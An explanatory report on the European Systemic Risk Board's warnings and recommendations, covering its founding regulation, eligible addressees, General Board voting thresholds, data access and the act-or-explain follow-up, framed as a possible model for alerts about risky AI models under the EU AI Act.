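# Warnings and act-or-explain recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board, and what an AI expert-alert procedure could copy

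## What the European Systemic Risk Board is and what it can issue

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is the European Union body that monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. This work is called macroprudential, in contrast to ordinary (microprudential) supervision, which concerns the safety of individual firms. The ESRB began work in January 2011 in Frankfurt, with the President of the European Central Bank (ECB) as its chair. It can issue a warning that a serious risk exists, and it can recommend that an authority address the risk by a given date. An authority that receives a recommendation must act on it or explain why it has not. The ESRB cannot give orders, and it does not supervise any bank, insurer or fund.

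The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a scientific panel of independent experts with a comparable job. The panel can alert regulators to a risky AI model, and the regulators then decide what to do. The ESRB has been giving advice that its recipients may refuse for more than fifteen years, so its rules are a natural source of ideas for how such alerts should work.

### Why the EU created it

Before the financial crisis of 2008, supervisors in the EU looked at firms one by one. Each bank can look sound on its own, but if dozens hold the same assets and borrow from the same lenders, a fall in the price of those assets may force them all to sell at once. No authority had the task of looking for such patterns across the EU. The ESRB's *Building on a decade of success* (2024), a review by a High-Level Group of four senior figures from the ESRB's own bodies, traces the ESRB's creation to this gap.

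*Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), which set up the ESRB, opens with the legislators' reasons for creating it. They wrote that supervisors had failed to foresee macroprudential problems and to prevent excessive risks from building up. More relevant here, they also wrote that responsibility for macroprudential analysis was "fragmented" among authorities at different levels, with no mechanism to ensure that anyone issued clear warnings, followed them up and turned them into action.

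In November 2008 the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, asked a group under Jacques de Larosière, a former governor of the Banque de France, how to strengthen supervision. The group reported on 25 February 2009 and called for an EU-level body to oversee risk in the financial system as a whole. The Commission backed the idea in March and proposed the ESRB by name in May, and the national governments gave their support in June. On 24 November 2010 the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, in which national ministers sit, adopted the regulation that created the ESRB.

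De Larosière's group had also argued that monitoring the whole financial system is pointless unless the findings somehow change how supervisors treat individual firms. The legislators repeated this argument and tried to make the connection by giving supervisors seats on the ESRB and letting it advise them. As the legal basis, they used Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the sake of the single market. They cited a 2006 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the legislature may use this power to set up a body where "non-binding supporting and framework measures" seem appropriate. The ESRB's reliance on soft law, meaning official measures that guide conduct without being legally binding, was therefore part of the legal case for creating it.

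### Its parts and its neighbours

The General Board makes the decisions. It has 37 voting members, most of them heads of national central banks, and meets at least four times a year. A smaller Steering Committee prepares those meetings and reviews the papers for them. A Secretariat does the daily work.

Two advisory committees supply analysis. The Advisory Technical Committee draws its members from the central banks, supervisors and EU bodies that make up the ESRB, and the ESRB's High-Level Group calls it the organisation's "primary operational arm". The Advisory Scientific Committee consists of 15 outside experts, mostly academics, and the chair of the technical committee. The scientific committee's chair and two vice-chairs vote on the General Board, which gives the outside experts some say in decisions.

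The ESRB has no legal personality, so it cannot sign contracts or own property in its own name. It relies on the ECB for its Secretariat and for analytical, statistical, administrative and logistical support, under a companion regulation of the same year.

The ESRB is part of a network called the European System of Financial Supervision, which also includes the national supervisors and three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), one each for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. The ESRB tells the ESAs about systemic risks, and the ESAs, national supervisors and central banks supply it with data. Under the European Union's consolidated text of the regulation, the ESRB normally receives data from the ESAs in summary form, so that it cannot identify individual firms. If it wants data on a particular firm, it must explain why that firm matters to the whole system. The High-Level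 Group asked in 2024 for "immediate and automatic" access to detailed data, which suggests that the limit hampers the ESRB's analysts in practice.

The ESRB uses this material to update a risk assessment every quarter, marking each risk yellow (systemic), orange (elevated) or red (severe). At its June 2026 meeting, the General Board judged that general economic and financial risks had eased but that cyber risk had become severe, according to the ESRB's *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting* (2026). The Board adopted a warning about cyber risk the same day.

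### Warnings and recommendations

Both instruments concern systemic risk, which Article 2(c) of the EU regulation defines as the danger of a disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the real economy (the part that makes goods, provides services and employs people), whether across the EU or in one or more member states, and the working of the single market. The reference to individual member states dates from 2019; the 2010 definition mentioned only the single market and the real economy in general. The definition does not confine the ESRB to banks, because any type of financial firm, market or infrastructure may count as systemically important to some degree.

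Article 3(2) tasks the ESRB with issuing warnings where systemic risks are "significant", and recommendations "for remedial action in response to the risks identified". Under Article 16(1), when the ESRB identifies significant risks to financial stability, it "shall provide warnings and, where appropriate, issue recommendations", which may include proposals for new legislation. This wording requires the ESRB to issue a warning once it has found a significant risk, but lets it decide whether to issue a recommendation. In practice, it has issued more recommendations than warnings.

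A recommendation must also include a timeline for the response, and its addressee (the authority, state or EU body to which the ESRB directs it) must report back. The regulation sets neither requirement for warnings.

In its latest warning, *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), adopted on 25 June, the ESRB's General Board told EU institutions and member states that the most capable AI models can now turn a software flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, while human experts used to need days or weeks. Banks normally test a software patch before they install it. If too many critical flaws come to light at once, they may have to choose between staying exposed and installing patches with less testing, which could cause an outage. The General Board expected AI to strengthen defenders too, but more slowly than attackers.

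The warning does include advice, for instance that supervisors should make sure that payment systems have adequate protection and that the directors of financial firms take the threat seriously. But the ESRB set no deadline for acting on the advice and didn't ask for a report. The only deadline for banks in the text, 31 October 2026, comes from the ECB, which in its separate role as a banking supervisor had asked the large banks it oversees for action plans. The ESRB undertook to review the matter every quarter and consider further steps.

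In September 2025 the ESRB adopted a recommendation on stablecoins, which are crypto-tokens designed to hold a fixed value against a currency. It concerned schemes in which one issuer inside the EU and another outside it issue the same coin. According to its annual report for 2025, the ESRB asked the Commission to treat such schemes as not permitted under the EU's existing crypto law, or else to develop safeguards against the risks. The Commission can decline, but it must then justify its inaction.

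The ESRB can also use a warning as a first step. Between 2016 and 2021 it warned 18 countries about their housing markets, and according to the High-Level Group all 18 tightened their rules, mostly by requiring banks to hold more capital or by limiting what households could borrow. The ESRB later judged the measures sufficient in eight countries and insufficient in ten. It then sent recommendations to eight of those ten, and the General Board postponed its decision on the other two, Bulgaria and Croatia, until early 2025. It is hard to know how much of the tightening the warnings caused, since authorities facing a housing boom have their own reasons to act.

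The ESRB can issue another kind of warning for emergencies. If it concludes that an emergency may arise, it sends the Council a confidential warning with an assessment of the situation. The Council can then adopt a decision, addressed to the ESAs, declaring that an emergency exists.

### How many it has issued

In December 2024 the High-Level Group counted 30 ESRB recommendations and four warnings. It counted each round of warnings as one, although in the housing rounds the ESRB sent a separate document to every country concerned. The AI warning is the fifth round on the ESRB's public list, *Warnings*, and brings the number of separate warnings to 20.

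| Adopted | Addressees | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2016 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom | Housing markets |
| 27 June 2019 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland, Norway | Housing markets |
| 2 December 2021 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | Housing markets |
| 22 September 2022 | The EU and its financial supervisors | General vulnerability of the financial system after Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
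| 25 June 2026 | All EU institutions and member states | Cyber risk from frontier AI models |

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are outside the EU but appear here because they belong to the European Economic Area, which extends much of EU financial law to them.

The figure of 30 recommendations covers only those the ESRB issued on its own initiative. The High-Level Group left out two that EU banking law required the ESRB to give, on capital requirements in Norway and Portugal, and a long series of amendments to a 2015 recommendation on reciprocity. A national capital rule often binds only the banks based in that country. On request, the ESRB can recommend that other countries apply the same rule to their own banks' lending there, and each such request means another amendment. Of the six recommendations the ESRB published between April 2025 and March 2026, five were such amendments. The sixth,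 on stablecoins, raises the own-initiative total to 31. The ESRB's public list, *Recommendations*, showed no later one as of August 2026.

### Legal force and the text now in force

An EU regulation is a law that applies in every member state without any national parliament having to pass it. The 2010 regulation that created the ESRB ends with the standard formula, "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". The ESRB's main products, warnings and recommendations, are not binding. Article 288 TFEU sets out five kinds of EU legal act (regulations, directives, decisions, recommendations and opinions) and provides that recommendations and opinions have no binding force. Warnings are not among the five. The duty to answer a recommendation is binding, however, because it is in the regulation itself.

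Parliament and the Council have amended that regulation twice. The larger revision, Regulation 2019/2176 of 18 December 2019, introduced the new definition of systemic risk, made the ECB President the permanent chair, and lengthened the list of possible addressees. The 2010 text had made the ECB President chair only for a first term of five years. Regulation 2025/2088 of 8 October 2025 concerns the exchange of information and changes only Articles 8(3) and 15. For example, it requires the ESRB to pass data on to other authorities that are entitled to them. The articles on warnings and recommendations therefore still have their 2019 wording in the version in force since 10 November 2025.

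A further revision may come, but there is little sign of one. Article 20 required the Commission to report by 31 December 2024 on whether the ESRB's mission or organisation needed review, and to consider alternative models. The Commission appears not to have published that report. The chapter on institutional matters in the ESRB's annual report for the year to March 2026 mentions neither a Commission report nor a Commission proposal to change the ESRB's powers. The first full review was late. The 2010 legislators wanted it by December 2013, but the Commission delivered its report on the ESRB in August 2014, as the European Parliament's *Macro-prudential oversight of the financial system* (2014) records, and the resulting amendments took until 2019.

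The ESRB has also reviewed itself. Its High-Level Group wrote a 2024 report as a contribution to the Article 20 review and found the mandate "fit for purpose". The group wanted legal changes on access to data and on the Secretariat, and thought the General Board should appoint the Secretariat's head for a five-year term. It did not ask for binding powers. In June 2025 the General Board chose to concentrate on better risk analysis and a system-wide approach to policy.

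In a December 2025 proposal to the Commission, the ESRB (2025) counted around 90 tasks that other EU laws had given it, such as delivering opinions on national capital rules. It suggested dropping or streamlining about 30 of them, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ESRB report on the simplification of ESRB tasks through legislative amendments* (2025). All of these tasks lie outside the founding regulation, so the proposal would not change the ESRB's power to issue warnings and recommendations.

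## Who can receive a warning or recommendation

The ESRB can address warnings and recommendations only to the public bodies listed in Article 16(2) of its founding regulation, not to banks, insurers, funds or other private firms. If it thinks banks should hold more capital against mortgages, it has to address the recommendation to an authority that can require them to. The table combines the original 2010 list with the 2019 additions.

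| Addressee | On the list since | Role or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Union (the EU as a whole) | 2010 | No limit stated |
| Member states | 2010 | One, several or all |
| ESAs | 2010 | Draft detailed rules and coordinate national supervisors |
| National supervisory authorities | 2010 | The ESRB must also inform the member state |
| National macroprudential authorities | 2019 | Apply measures against systemic risk, such as extra capital requirements |
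| ECB | 2019 | Only for its tasks in banking supervision |
| National resolution authorities | 2019 | Restructure or wind up failing banks |
| Single Resolution Board | 2019 | EU agency that does the same for the largest banks in the banking union |
| European Commission | 2010 | Recommendations only, about EU legislation |

The ESRB's High-Level Group found that the 24 recommendations whose follow-up the ESRB had assessed by late 2024 each had between one and 90 addressees. The ESRB often divides the work among them. In a 2019 recommendation on data about foreign bank branches, for example, it addressed one part to the Commission and another to the European Banking Authority (one of the ESAs).

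### Why the list grew in 2019

In 2010 national authorities supervised almost all of Europe's banks. From 2014 the banking union moved much of this work to the EU level. The ECB took over direct supervision of the largest banks in the euro area, and the new Single Resolution Board became responsible for dealing with them if they failed. If the ESRB could send recommendations only to national supervisors, a recommendation about the supervision of those banks would have gone to the wrong authority.

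*Regulation (EU) 2019/2176 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) cites the banking union in its recitals (the introductory reasons) among the changes to the ESRB's environment, and names the ECB, the national resolution authorities and the Single Resolution Board as addressees to add. Its recitals contain no reason for adding national macroprudential authorities. The legislators probably added them because many countries had by then given the power over system-wide measures to a central bank or a committee, which the phrase "national supervisory authorities" does not obviously cover.

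The ECB's entry refers to three provisions of the law that made it a supervisor. They cover its supervision of banks in the banking union, its role towards branches of banks from other member states, and its right to set stricter capital buffers than a national authority has chosen. The European Parliament, summarising the Commission's 2017 proposal for the amendment, described these as supervisory tasks, separate from monetary policy. The ESRB therefore cannot use Article 16(2) to recommend that the ECB change its interest rates. The General Board may still discuss how monetary conditions affect financial stability, provided it respects central banks' independence.

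The last sentence of Article 16(2) deals with the Commission separately, since requests to change EU law naturally go to it. In 2022 the ESRB recommended that the Commission consider rules on commercial property lending that would apply to every type of lender, and it also addressed its 2025 stablecoin recommendation to the Commission. Although that sentence covers only recommendations, the ESRB sent its 2026 warning on AI to all EU institutions, presumably because they form part of "the Union".

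### What "in particular" leaves open

Under Article 16(2), the ESRB addresses its warnings and recommendations "in particular" to the bodies on the list. Those words usually introduce examples, so the ESRB could presumably also address a body that is not listed, such as the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority, created in 2024. The 2025 amendment allowed that authority to request data from the ESRB but did not add it to the list.

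The ESRB would gain little from sending a recommendation to a body not listed in Article 16(2). Under Article 17(1) of the European Union's consolidated text, the duty to reply applies only to "the addressees listed in Article 16(2)", so an unlisted body could ignore the recommendation without having to explain why.

There is some evidence that the ESRB has used this freedom. It addressed its 2015 recommendation on reciprocity to the national authorities that set macroprudential measures, and added macroprudential authorities as addressees four years later. This evidence is inconclusive, however, because some of those authorities were also supervisors, and the ESRB could have regarded the others as part of their member state.

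Article 16(2) does not expressly prohibit the ESRB from addressing a private bank, but there is a strong case against reading it to allow this. Everyone on the list is a public authority or a state. The limit on the ECB's entry would also be pointless if the ESRB could rely on the words "in particular" to address the ECB on any subject. When the legislators wanted new addressees in 2019, they amended the list. The ESRB itself appears to treat the list as complete, since its annual report for 2025 gives only the same nine kinds of addressee.

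A warning or recommendation may still be meant for private firms. In its general warning of September 2022, the ESRB urged private institutions and market participants to prepare for unlikely but severe events. Firms had no duty to act on the warning unless a supervisor took it up.

The list of addressees includes "the Union", but the EU has no single office that could answer a recommendation. In 2010 the legislators imposed a duty to reply on the Commission, member states, ESAs and national supervisors, but not on the Union. The 2019 wording covers every listed addressee, including the Union, but the legislators did not settle which institution should reply for it.

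### What a measure contains

A warning or recommendation may be general, like the 2022 warning, or specific, like those on housing. Some of the ESRB's recommendations help design the EU's macroprudential rules, others respond to a particular risk across countries, and the rest deal with a risk in one country.

Recommendations need a timeline, but Article 16 sets no minimum or maximum period, so the General Board can allow a few months or several years. The article also lets the ESRB decide how much evidence to include in the text.

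The colour code is a looser requirement. Article 16(4) obliges the ESRB to develop a colour-coded scale of risk together with the other members of the supervisory network. Its warnings and recommendations must then state the risk's category on that scale, but only "on a case-by-case basis, and where appropriate", so the ESRB can omit the colour. A given colour also doesn't oblige the ESRB to issue anything, because under Article 16(1) the duty to warn depends on whether a risk is "significant".

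The High-Level Group wanted to tighten this connection. Ideally, it argued, published indicators would feed into the colour-coded assessment, which would trigger warnings and recommendations. National authorities and firms could then anticipate a measure and act before it arrived. At the time, the ESRB published the assessment only once a year, in its annual report, so outsiders had little chance of doing this.

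### Who gets a copy

When the ESRB sends a warning or recommendation to its addressees, it must send copies at the same time to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESAs. If the addressee is a national supervisor, the ESRB must also inform that supervisor's member state. An addressee therefore cannot hide an unwelcome recommendation from these institutions, even one the ESRB has not published.

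Fewer institutions received copies of warnings and recommendations under the 2010 rules. Parliament received none, and the ESAs received one only when the addressee was a national supervisor. Legislators in 2010 justified sending copies to other institutions as a way to increase the "influence and legitimacy" of the ESRB's measures. In 2019, legislators added recipients to strengthen "democratic control and transparency".

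Strict confidentiality rules apply to the copies. If a warning or recommendation is not public, the General Board must, where appropriate, require the recipients to sign a confidentiality agreement. The 2010 recitals also provide for sending warnings and recommendations to the Economic and Financial Committee, a group of senior officials that prepares the Council's discussions, as soon as the ESRB adopts them.

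### How the ESRB gets its information

The ESRB cannot address a recommendation to a bank, and Article 15 gives it no power to demand data from one either. It depends on other authorities, which must supply "all the information necessary" for its tasks. The article sets an order for its requests:

1. The ESRB first takes account of the statistics that the EU's statistical offices and central banks already produce.
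2. It may then ask an ESA, normally for summary data.
3. If the data are unavailable or late, it may turn to central banks, national supervisors or national statistics offices.
4. If that fails too, it may ask the member state.

To request data on a single firm, the ESRB must also show that the firm matters and explain why it needs the data in current market conditions. If the data are supervisory, it must first consult the relevant ESA. The ESA cannot veto the request, but if it considers the request unjustified or disproportionate, it must return it without delay and ask for further justification. It can do this only once. After the ESRB has supplied the justification, the authority that received the request must hand over the data if it has legal access to them.

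Until 2019 the ESRB had to consult the relevant European Supervisory Authority about every request for detailed data. The legislators then limited this requirement to information "of a supervisory nature", so the ESRB no longer has to consult the authority about requests for purely statistical data.

### The complaint about slow access

The High-Level Group reported in 2024 that the ESAs had fulfilled all of the ESRB's requests and that the ESRB had never needed to go around them to national authorities. It criticised the process as "cumbersome and slow".

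The ESRB's chair had made the same complaint to the Council that August in a letter sent on the General Board's behalf, *Data sharing between the European Supervisory Authorities and the ESRB* (Lagarde, 2024). According to the letter, the ESRB receives some detailed data automatically once firms have reported them, for instance on derivatives, investment funds, securitisations and bank loans. It has to request other data separately, including the balance sheets of individual banks and insurers and market data from before trades take place.

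Both documents describe how this affected the ESRB in crises. During the market turmoil of March 2020 and the several bank failures of March 2023, it lacked immediate access to balance sheets, so it could not gauge how problems with banks' and insurers' assets were interacting with pressure on their liabilities. In the 2022 energy crisis, it lacked the pre-trade data needed to analyse in good time how the design of energy markets was affecting liquidity (how easily participants could trade).

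To request data on a single firm, the ESRB must explain why that firm matters, but its analysts may need the data to find that out. The High-Level Group pointed to the American bank failures of 2023 as evidence that a group of similar firms can threaten the system even if none of them is important alone.

The complaint comes from an interested party, since the group's four members all held senior posts in the ESRB. Lagarde called the delay "considerable" but did not say how many days it lasted. One reason for some restriction is that supervisors hold commercially sensitive data, and each transfer creates another chance of a leak. But the request procedure is a weak safeguard if the ESAs always grant requests in the end. The ESRB's staff are already bound by professional secrecy, so the procedure mostly adds delay.

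The automatic access that the High-Level Group wanted would require amending the ESRB's regulation. The group supported the European Parliament's *Amending certain financial services and investment support Regulations* (2024), adopted that March. The text would have required the ESAs and the ECB to give the ESRB all relevant information "without undue delay after it becomes available", along with their own analysis of it. The ESRB would have had to justify requests for single-firm data only when it asked national authorities for information it still lacked.

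The General Board wanted this arrangement for the ESAs but saw no need to include the ECB, whose statistics it already received. The ECB had its own concerns about the text and suggested limiting automatic sharing to regular reports on standard forms, which would exclude one-off inquiries and processed data.

### The sharing rules of 2025

The Council had preferred a narrower approach, in which authorities would reuse one another's data so that firms would not have to report the same thing twice. Lagarde warned that this would not widen the ESRB's automatic access to data, because authorities could obtain only the data that other EU law already entitled them to.

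The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2088 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), took the narrower approach. An authority that requests data from the ESRB must cite the EU law that entitles it to them. The ESRB then informs the authority that supplied the data, unless the data are anonymous or the ESRB has processed them to protect confidential information. The ESAs must share data on similar terms, and the ESRB is one of the authorities that can request data from them.

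These rules help data circulate, but they do not resolve the ESRB's main complaint. The ESAs share data on request, not by default. If the new rules conflict with other EU rules on exchanging information, the other rules prevail. Article 15 also keeps the old procedure for single-firm data, which requires the ESRB to give its reasons and consult the relevant ESA.

The legislators also allowed the ESRB to give anonymised data to researchers and financial firms for research and innovation, but only if the authority that originally obtained the data consents.

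In its annual report for 2025, which runs to March 2026, the ESRB again listed fragmented access to data among the obstacles to its work, this time in a study with the ECB of the links between banks and other financial firms. By 11 November 2027, the ESRB must report to the Commission on every legal obstacle that prevents it from exchanging information, and the Commission must propose changes to the law "where appropriate". The ESAs have until November 2030 to study whether a single reporting system for the whole financial sector is feasible.

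## How the General Board votes

The General Board can adopt a warning by a majority of the voting members present. It needs two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a recommendation, and to publish a warning or recommendation.

### The 37 votes

Article 6 of the founding regulation lists the voting members, who have one vote each.

| Voting members | Votes |
|---|---|
| President and Vice-President of the ECB | 2 |
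| Governors of the national central banks, or a senior official of another national authority | 27 |
| Representative of the Commission | 1 |
| Chairs of the three ESAs | 3 |
| Chair and two vice-chairs of the Advisory Scientific Committee | 3 |
| Chair of the Advisory Technical Committee | 1 |
| Total | 37 |

Central banks can fill 29 of the 37 voting seats, or 78%. If everyone votes, a recommendation needs 25 votes, so the central banks could adopt one without support from any of the other eight members. The scientific committee's three leaders hold 8% of the votes. The General Board appoints them on a proposal from the ESRB's Chair.

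Since 2019, some member states may let a senior official from an authority other than the central bank vote instead of the governor. They may do so if that authority has the power to set extra capital requirements under EU banking law and the leading role in financial stability in its field.

The technical committee's chair may also come from a central bank. The General Board adopted its rules of procedure, Decision ESRB/2011/1, in January 2011. Under the Danish text, *Afgørelse af Det Europæiske Udvalg for Systemiske Ricisi af 20. januar 2011* (2011), the ESRB's Chair proposes three candidates, who may be committee members or senior staff of any ESRB member institution, and the General Board chooses one by secret ballot.

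### Members without a vote

Financial supervisors mostly attend without a vote. Each member state has one voting member and one non-voting senior representative, who usually comes from a supervisor or a macroprudential authority. The other non-voting members under the regulation are the president of the Economic and Financial Committee, the chair of the Single Resolution Board and the chair of the Supervisory Board, which handles the ECB's banking supervision.

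The ESRB's public membership list, *General Board*, also includes the central bank governors of Iceland and Norway, an official from Liechtenstein's finance ministry, and a supervisor from each of the three countries. A member of the authority that enforces European Economic Area rules in those countries may attend when the subject concerns the authority's work.

A country with several supervisors can change its non-voting representative from one agenda item to the next. Only one supervisor sits at the main table, and the rest observe. If they cannot agree who should have the seat, the country's voting member decides, under the *Decision of the European Systemic Risk Board of 20 March 2020* (2020), which adapted the rules of procedure to the 2019 amendment. In most countries the voting member is the central bank governor, who can then choose which supervisor takes part in the discussion.

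### Impartiality and conflicts of interest

Article 7 requires members to act impartially and "solely in the interest of the Union as a whole". They may not seek or take instructions from a government, an EU institution or anyone else, and outsiders may not try to influence them. No member, voting or non-voting, may have a function in the financial industry. In 2019 the legislators also excluded anyone with a function in a member state's central government, such as an official of a national finance ministry.

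These rules do not require a governor to step aside when the General Board votes on a measure addressed to the governor's own country or central bank. Under the code of conduct, the ESRB's *Decision of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 March 2011* (2011), members are to avoid conflicts of interest, but these are defined as private or personal interests and cover a possible advantage for members or their relatives, friends and acquaintances. A governor who does not want the central bank criticised has no conflict under this definition. The ESRB's *Corporate governance* page still lists the code as in force.

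The ESRB's rules of procedure contain no recusal rule for voting members, so addressees can vote on measures addressed to them. Some critics see this as a design flaw. At the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), members of the main boards must declare before a meeting any interest that might prejudice their independence on an agenda item, and must then stay out of the discussion and vote on that item.

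The ESRB's rules allow some participants to be excluded from discussions, but only those from outside the EU, none of whom can vote. The General Board may ask members from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway to leave when it discusses a particular EU financial institution or member state. Guests from other countries may not attend such discussions. Within three working days of receiving the agenda, any member can ask for an item to be discussed without these participants, and the Secretariat keeps the member's name secret.

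### How many votes a measure needs

Under Article 10, the General Board normally decides by a simple majority of the voting members present, and this rule covers issuing warnings. It needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a recommendation or to make a warning or recommendation public. The exceptions don't include a finding that an addressee has ignored a recommendation without good reason, so the Board can apparently make one by simple majority. It would then need fewer votes to criticise an addressee's response than to issue the recommendation.

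The General Board needs a quorum of two-thirds of its voting members (25) to vote. If fewer attend, the Chair may call an extraordinary meeting, where one-third (13) is enough, but Article 18(1) always requires the full quorum of 25 for publication.

The table shows how many votes in favour a measure needs if nobody abstains.

| Voting members present | To adopt a warning | To adopt a recommendation | To publish either |
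|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (all) | 19 | 25 | 25 |
| 25 (ordinary quorum) | 13 | 17 | 17 |
| 13 (quorum at an extraordinary meeting) | 7 | 9 | Not possible |

At an ordinary meeting with the minimum attendance, 17 of the 37 members can adopt and publish a recommendation. At an extraordinary meeting with the minimum attendance, nine members can adopt a recommendation that the addressee must answer, but it must remain confidential until the General Board can vote on publication with a full quorum. The legislators probably wanted the ESRB to be able to act quickly in a crisis without letting a small group make an announcement that could unsettle markets.

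The difference between the thresholds also matters when everyone attends. A warning with 20 supporters out of 37 would pass, but those 20 could not publish it, because 13 opponents can block publication. Addressees have no duty to reply to a warning, so an unpublished warning puts little pressure on them.

Because the General Board votes by majority, no country can block a measure alone. The ESRB's High-Level Group gave this as the reason for majority voting, and said it also helped to overcome reluctance to act. A group as large as the eight countries warned about housing in 2016 could not block a recommendation either. If eight of today's 37 members voted against it and the rest supported it, it would pass with 29 votes.

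The Chair, who is the President of the ECB, has the casting vote in a tie. This vote can decide whether the General Board adopts a warning, but not whether it adopts a recommendation or publishes either kind of measure, because those decisions need a two-thirds majority. The ESRB's rules of procedure provide for a casting vote on all of these decisions, but the founding regulation, which sets the two-thirds requirement, ranks above those rules.

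### What happens when members abstain

Neither the regulation nor the rules of procedure mention abstentions, so their effect depends on the wording of the two thresholds. A warning needs a majority of the members present. Members who abstain are still present, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. A recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast, which normally means votes for or against, so an abstention reduces the number of votes in favour that it needs.

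A warning needs votes in favour from more than half of the voting members present, including those who abstain. A recommendation needs votes in favour from at least two-thirds of those who don't abstain. The threshold for a recommendation is therefore lower than for a warning when more than a quarter of the voting members present abstain. With all 37 members present, the numbers are as follows:

| Abstentions | Votes needed for a warning | Votes needed for a recommendation |
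|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 25 |
| 5 | 19 | 22 |
| 9 | 19 | 19 |
| 10 | 19 | 18 |
| 16 | 19 | 14 |

A recommendation is a stronger measure than a warning, but it is easier to adopt when ten or more members abstain. If 18 members voted for, nine against and ten abstained, a recommendation would pass and a warning would fail. The legislators are unlikely to have intended this. The General Board could avoid the problem by counting abstentions as "votes cast", but that would stretch the usual meaning of the term.

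On the ordinary reading, a recommendation doesn't need a minimum number of supporters. With 25 members present and 22 abstaining, it could pass by two votes to one. This assumes that abstaining members count towards the quorum, which was less clear before 2020. The Danish text of the earlier rules required two-thirds of the voting members to take part in the vote, and arguably a member who abstains does not take part. The ESRB's 2020 decision dropped that wording and requires a quorum of two-thirds of the voting members.

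Unlike a member who abstains, an absent member is not "present", so each absence lowers the total from which the majority for a warning is calculated, as long as there is still a quorum. If two of the 37 members abstain, a warning needs 19 votes, but if those two are absent, it needs 18.

### Attending, voting and reaching agreement

Article 9 requires members to attend in person, although they can meet by teleconference unless five voting members object (ten for an extraordinary meeting). A member who cannot attend may send a stand-in, who has no vote. Only a member who is unable to attend for at least three months may appoint an alternate with voting rights.

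The Chair sends out the agenda and papers at least ten days before an ordinary meeting. If the papers for an item arrive late, the Chair or any five members can have that item taken off the agenda. The Chair or a third of the voting members can call an extraordinary meeting, normally with two days' notice, or one day for a teleconference.

Under its rules of procedure, the General Board votes when the Chair calls for a vote, and the Chair must call one if any voting member asks. Otherwise, members can settle a matter by agreement. An earlier High-Level Group, which reviewed the ESRB in 2013, advised it to avoid formal votes when the rules do not require them.

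The General Board probably makes most of its decisions by consensus, although there is little public evidence of how often it votes. It has less room to decide recommendations without a vote, because Article 10 requires two-thirds of the votes cast. Members may still agree on a text beforehand and vote only as a formality. The voting thresholds affect these negotiations too, because members know how many opponents could block a measure.

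Outsiders cannot check how a governor voted on a measure about their own country. The meetings are confidential, and any account the General Board publishes must not let readers identify individual members. Five voting members can also ask the Chair for a secret ballot, which might help a governor who agrees with criticism of their country but does not want colleagues to know. Votes on appointments are always secret.

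The General Board can also decide in writing, without a meeting, unless at least five voting members object. Members normally have at least five working days to consider the proposal, and the next meeting's minutes must record any decision. Every voting member, or that member's alternate, must personally sign. This requirement is probably meant to prevent members from delegating the choice to their staff, but read literally, it would also let one person block a decision by refusing to sign. The rules don't specify how to count a majority of members "present" when there is no meeting.

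### From draft to publication

Before adopting a measure, the ESRB may ask central banks, supervisors, the ESAs and the Commission for technical advice. It may also seek the views of private firms and of possible addressees that have no seat on the General Board. The General Board can invite an addressee to present its case at a meeting, before or after adoption, and must take what it hears into account. Both the consultations and the invitation are optional, so an addressee has no right to a hearing.

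The measure must give reasons based on the importance of the systemic risk. The Chair or the head of the Secretariat signs it to certify that the text matches what the General Board decided. The decision to adopt the measure must state whether the measure will be public or confidential.

If the General Board is considering publication, it must follow these steps:

1. It informs the Council before deciding, "sufficiently in advance so that it is able to react".
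2. It votes on publication, with at least 25 voting members taking part and two-thirds of the votes cast in favour.
3. It tells the addressees before the measure comes out.
4. It publishes the measure on the ESRB's website and in the EU's Official Journal, in all the official languages.

The regulation does not set a number of days for either notice. It also does not give the Council a veto, so the General Board may publish even if the Council objects. The first notice is in some tension with the rules on impartiality. National ministers may learn through the Council that the ESRB is about to criticise their country in public, yet Article 7 forbids member states and EU institutions from trying to influence the General Board's members. The regulation does not explain how the Council can react without trying to influence them.

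Once a warning or recommendation is public, its addressees have the right to publish their own views and reasoning in response. If the General Board decides against publication, the addressees must keep the measure confidential and, where appropriate, so must the European Parliament, the Council and the ESAs.

### The simplified procedure of 2025

The General Board also has to approve a lot of routine work that other EU laws have assigned to the ESRB. The *Decision of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2025* (2025) created a shorter procedure for part of this work, following the High-Level Group's advice to review these tasks. The agenda may now have a separate section for items that the technical committee or one of its subgroups has already discussed in substance. The General Board can approve these items without discussing them again, but any member can insist on a written procedure.

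An annex lists 32 tasks related to designing financial rules and marks eight of them for the new procedure. All eight involve consulting or cooperating with other authorities, for example when the EU's securities markets authority considers whether to recognise a non-EU clearing house. The ESRB must review the annex at least every two years.

The ESRB still needs the majorities in Article 10 to issue warnings and recommendations on its own initiative, because the new procedure does not cover them.

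## The duty to act or explain, and the report to the Council

Under Article 17 of the founding regulation, once the General Board has adopted a recommendation, the addressee must report what it has done or justify doing nothing. The ESRB then judges the answer.

### The procedure step by step

Under the European Union's consolidated text, the follow-up runs as follows:

1. The ESRB sends the addressee the recommendation, with a timeline for the response.
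2. The addressee reports what it has done to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB. If it has not acted, it must "substantiate any inaction".
3. Where relevant, the ESRB passes the answers on to the ESAs in confidence.
4. The ESRB decides whether the addressee has followed the recommendation or adequately justified its inaction.
5. If the decision goes against the addressee, the ESRB informs the addressee, Parliament, the Council and the relevant ESAs, again in confidence.
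6. If the recommendation is public, Parliament may invite the ESRB's Chair to present the decision, and the addressee may ask to take part in an exchange of views.

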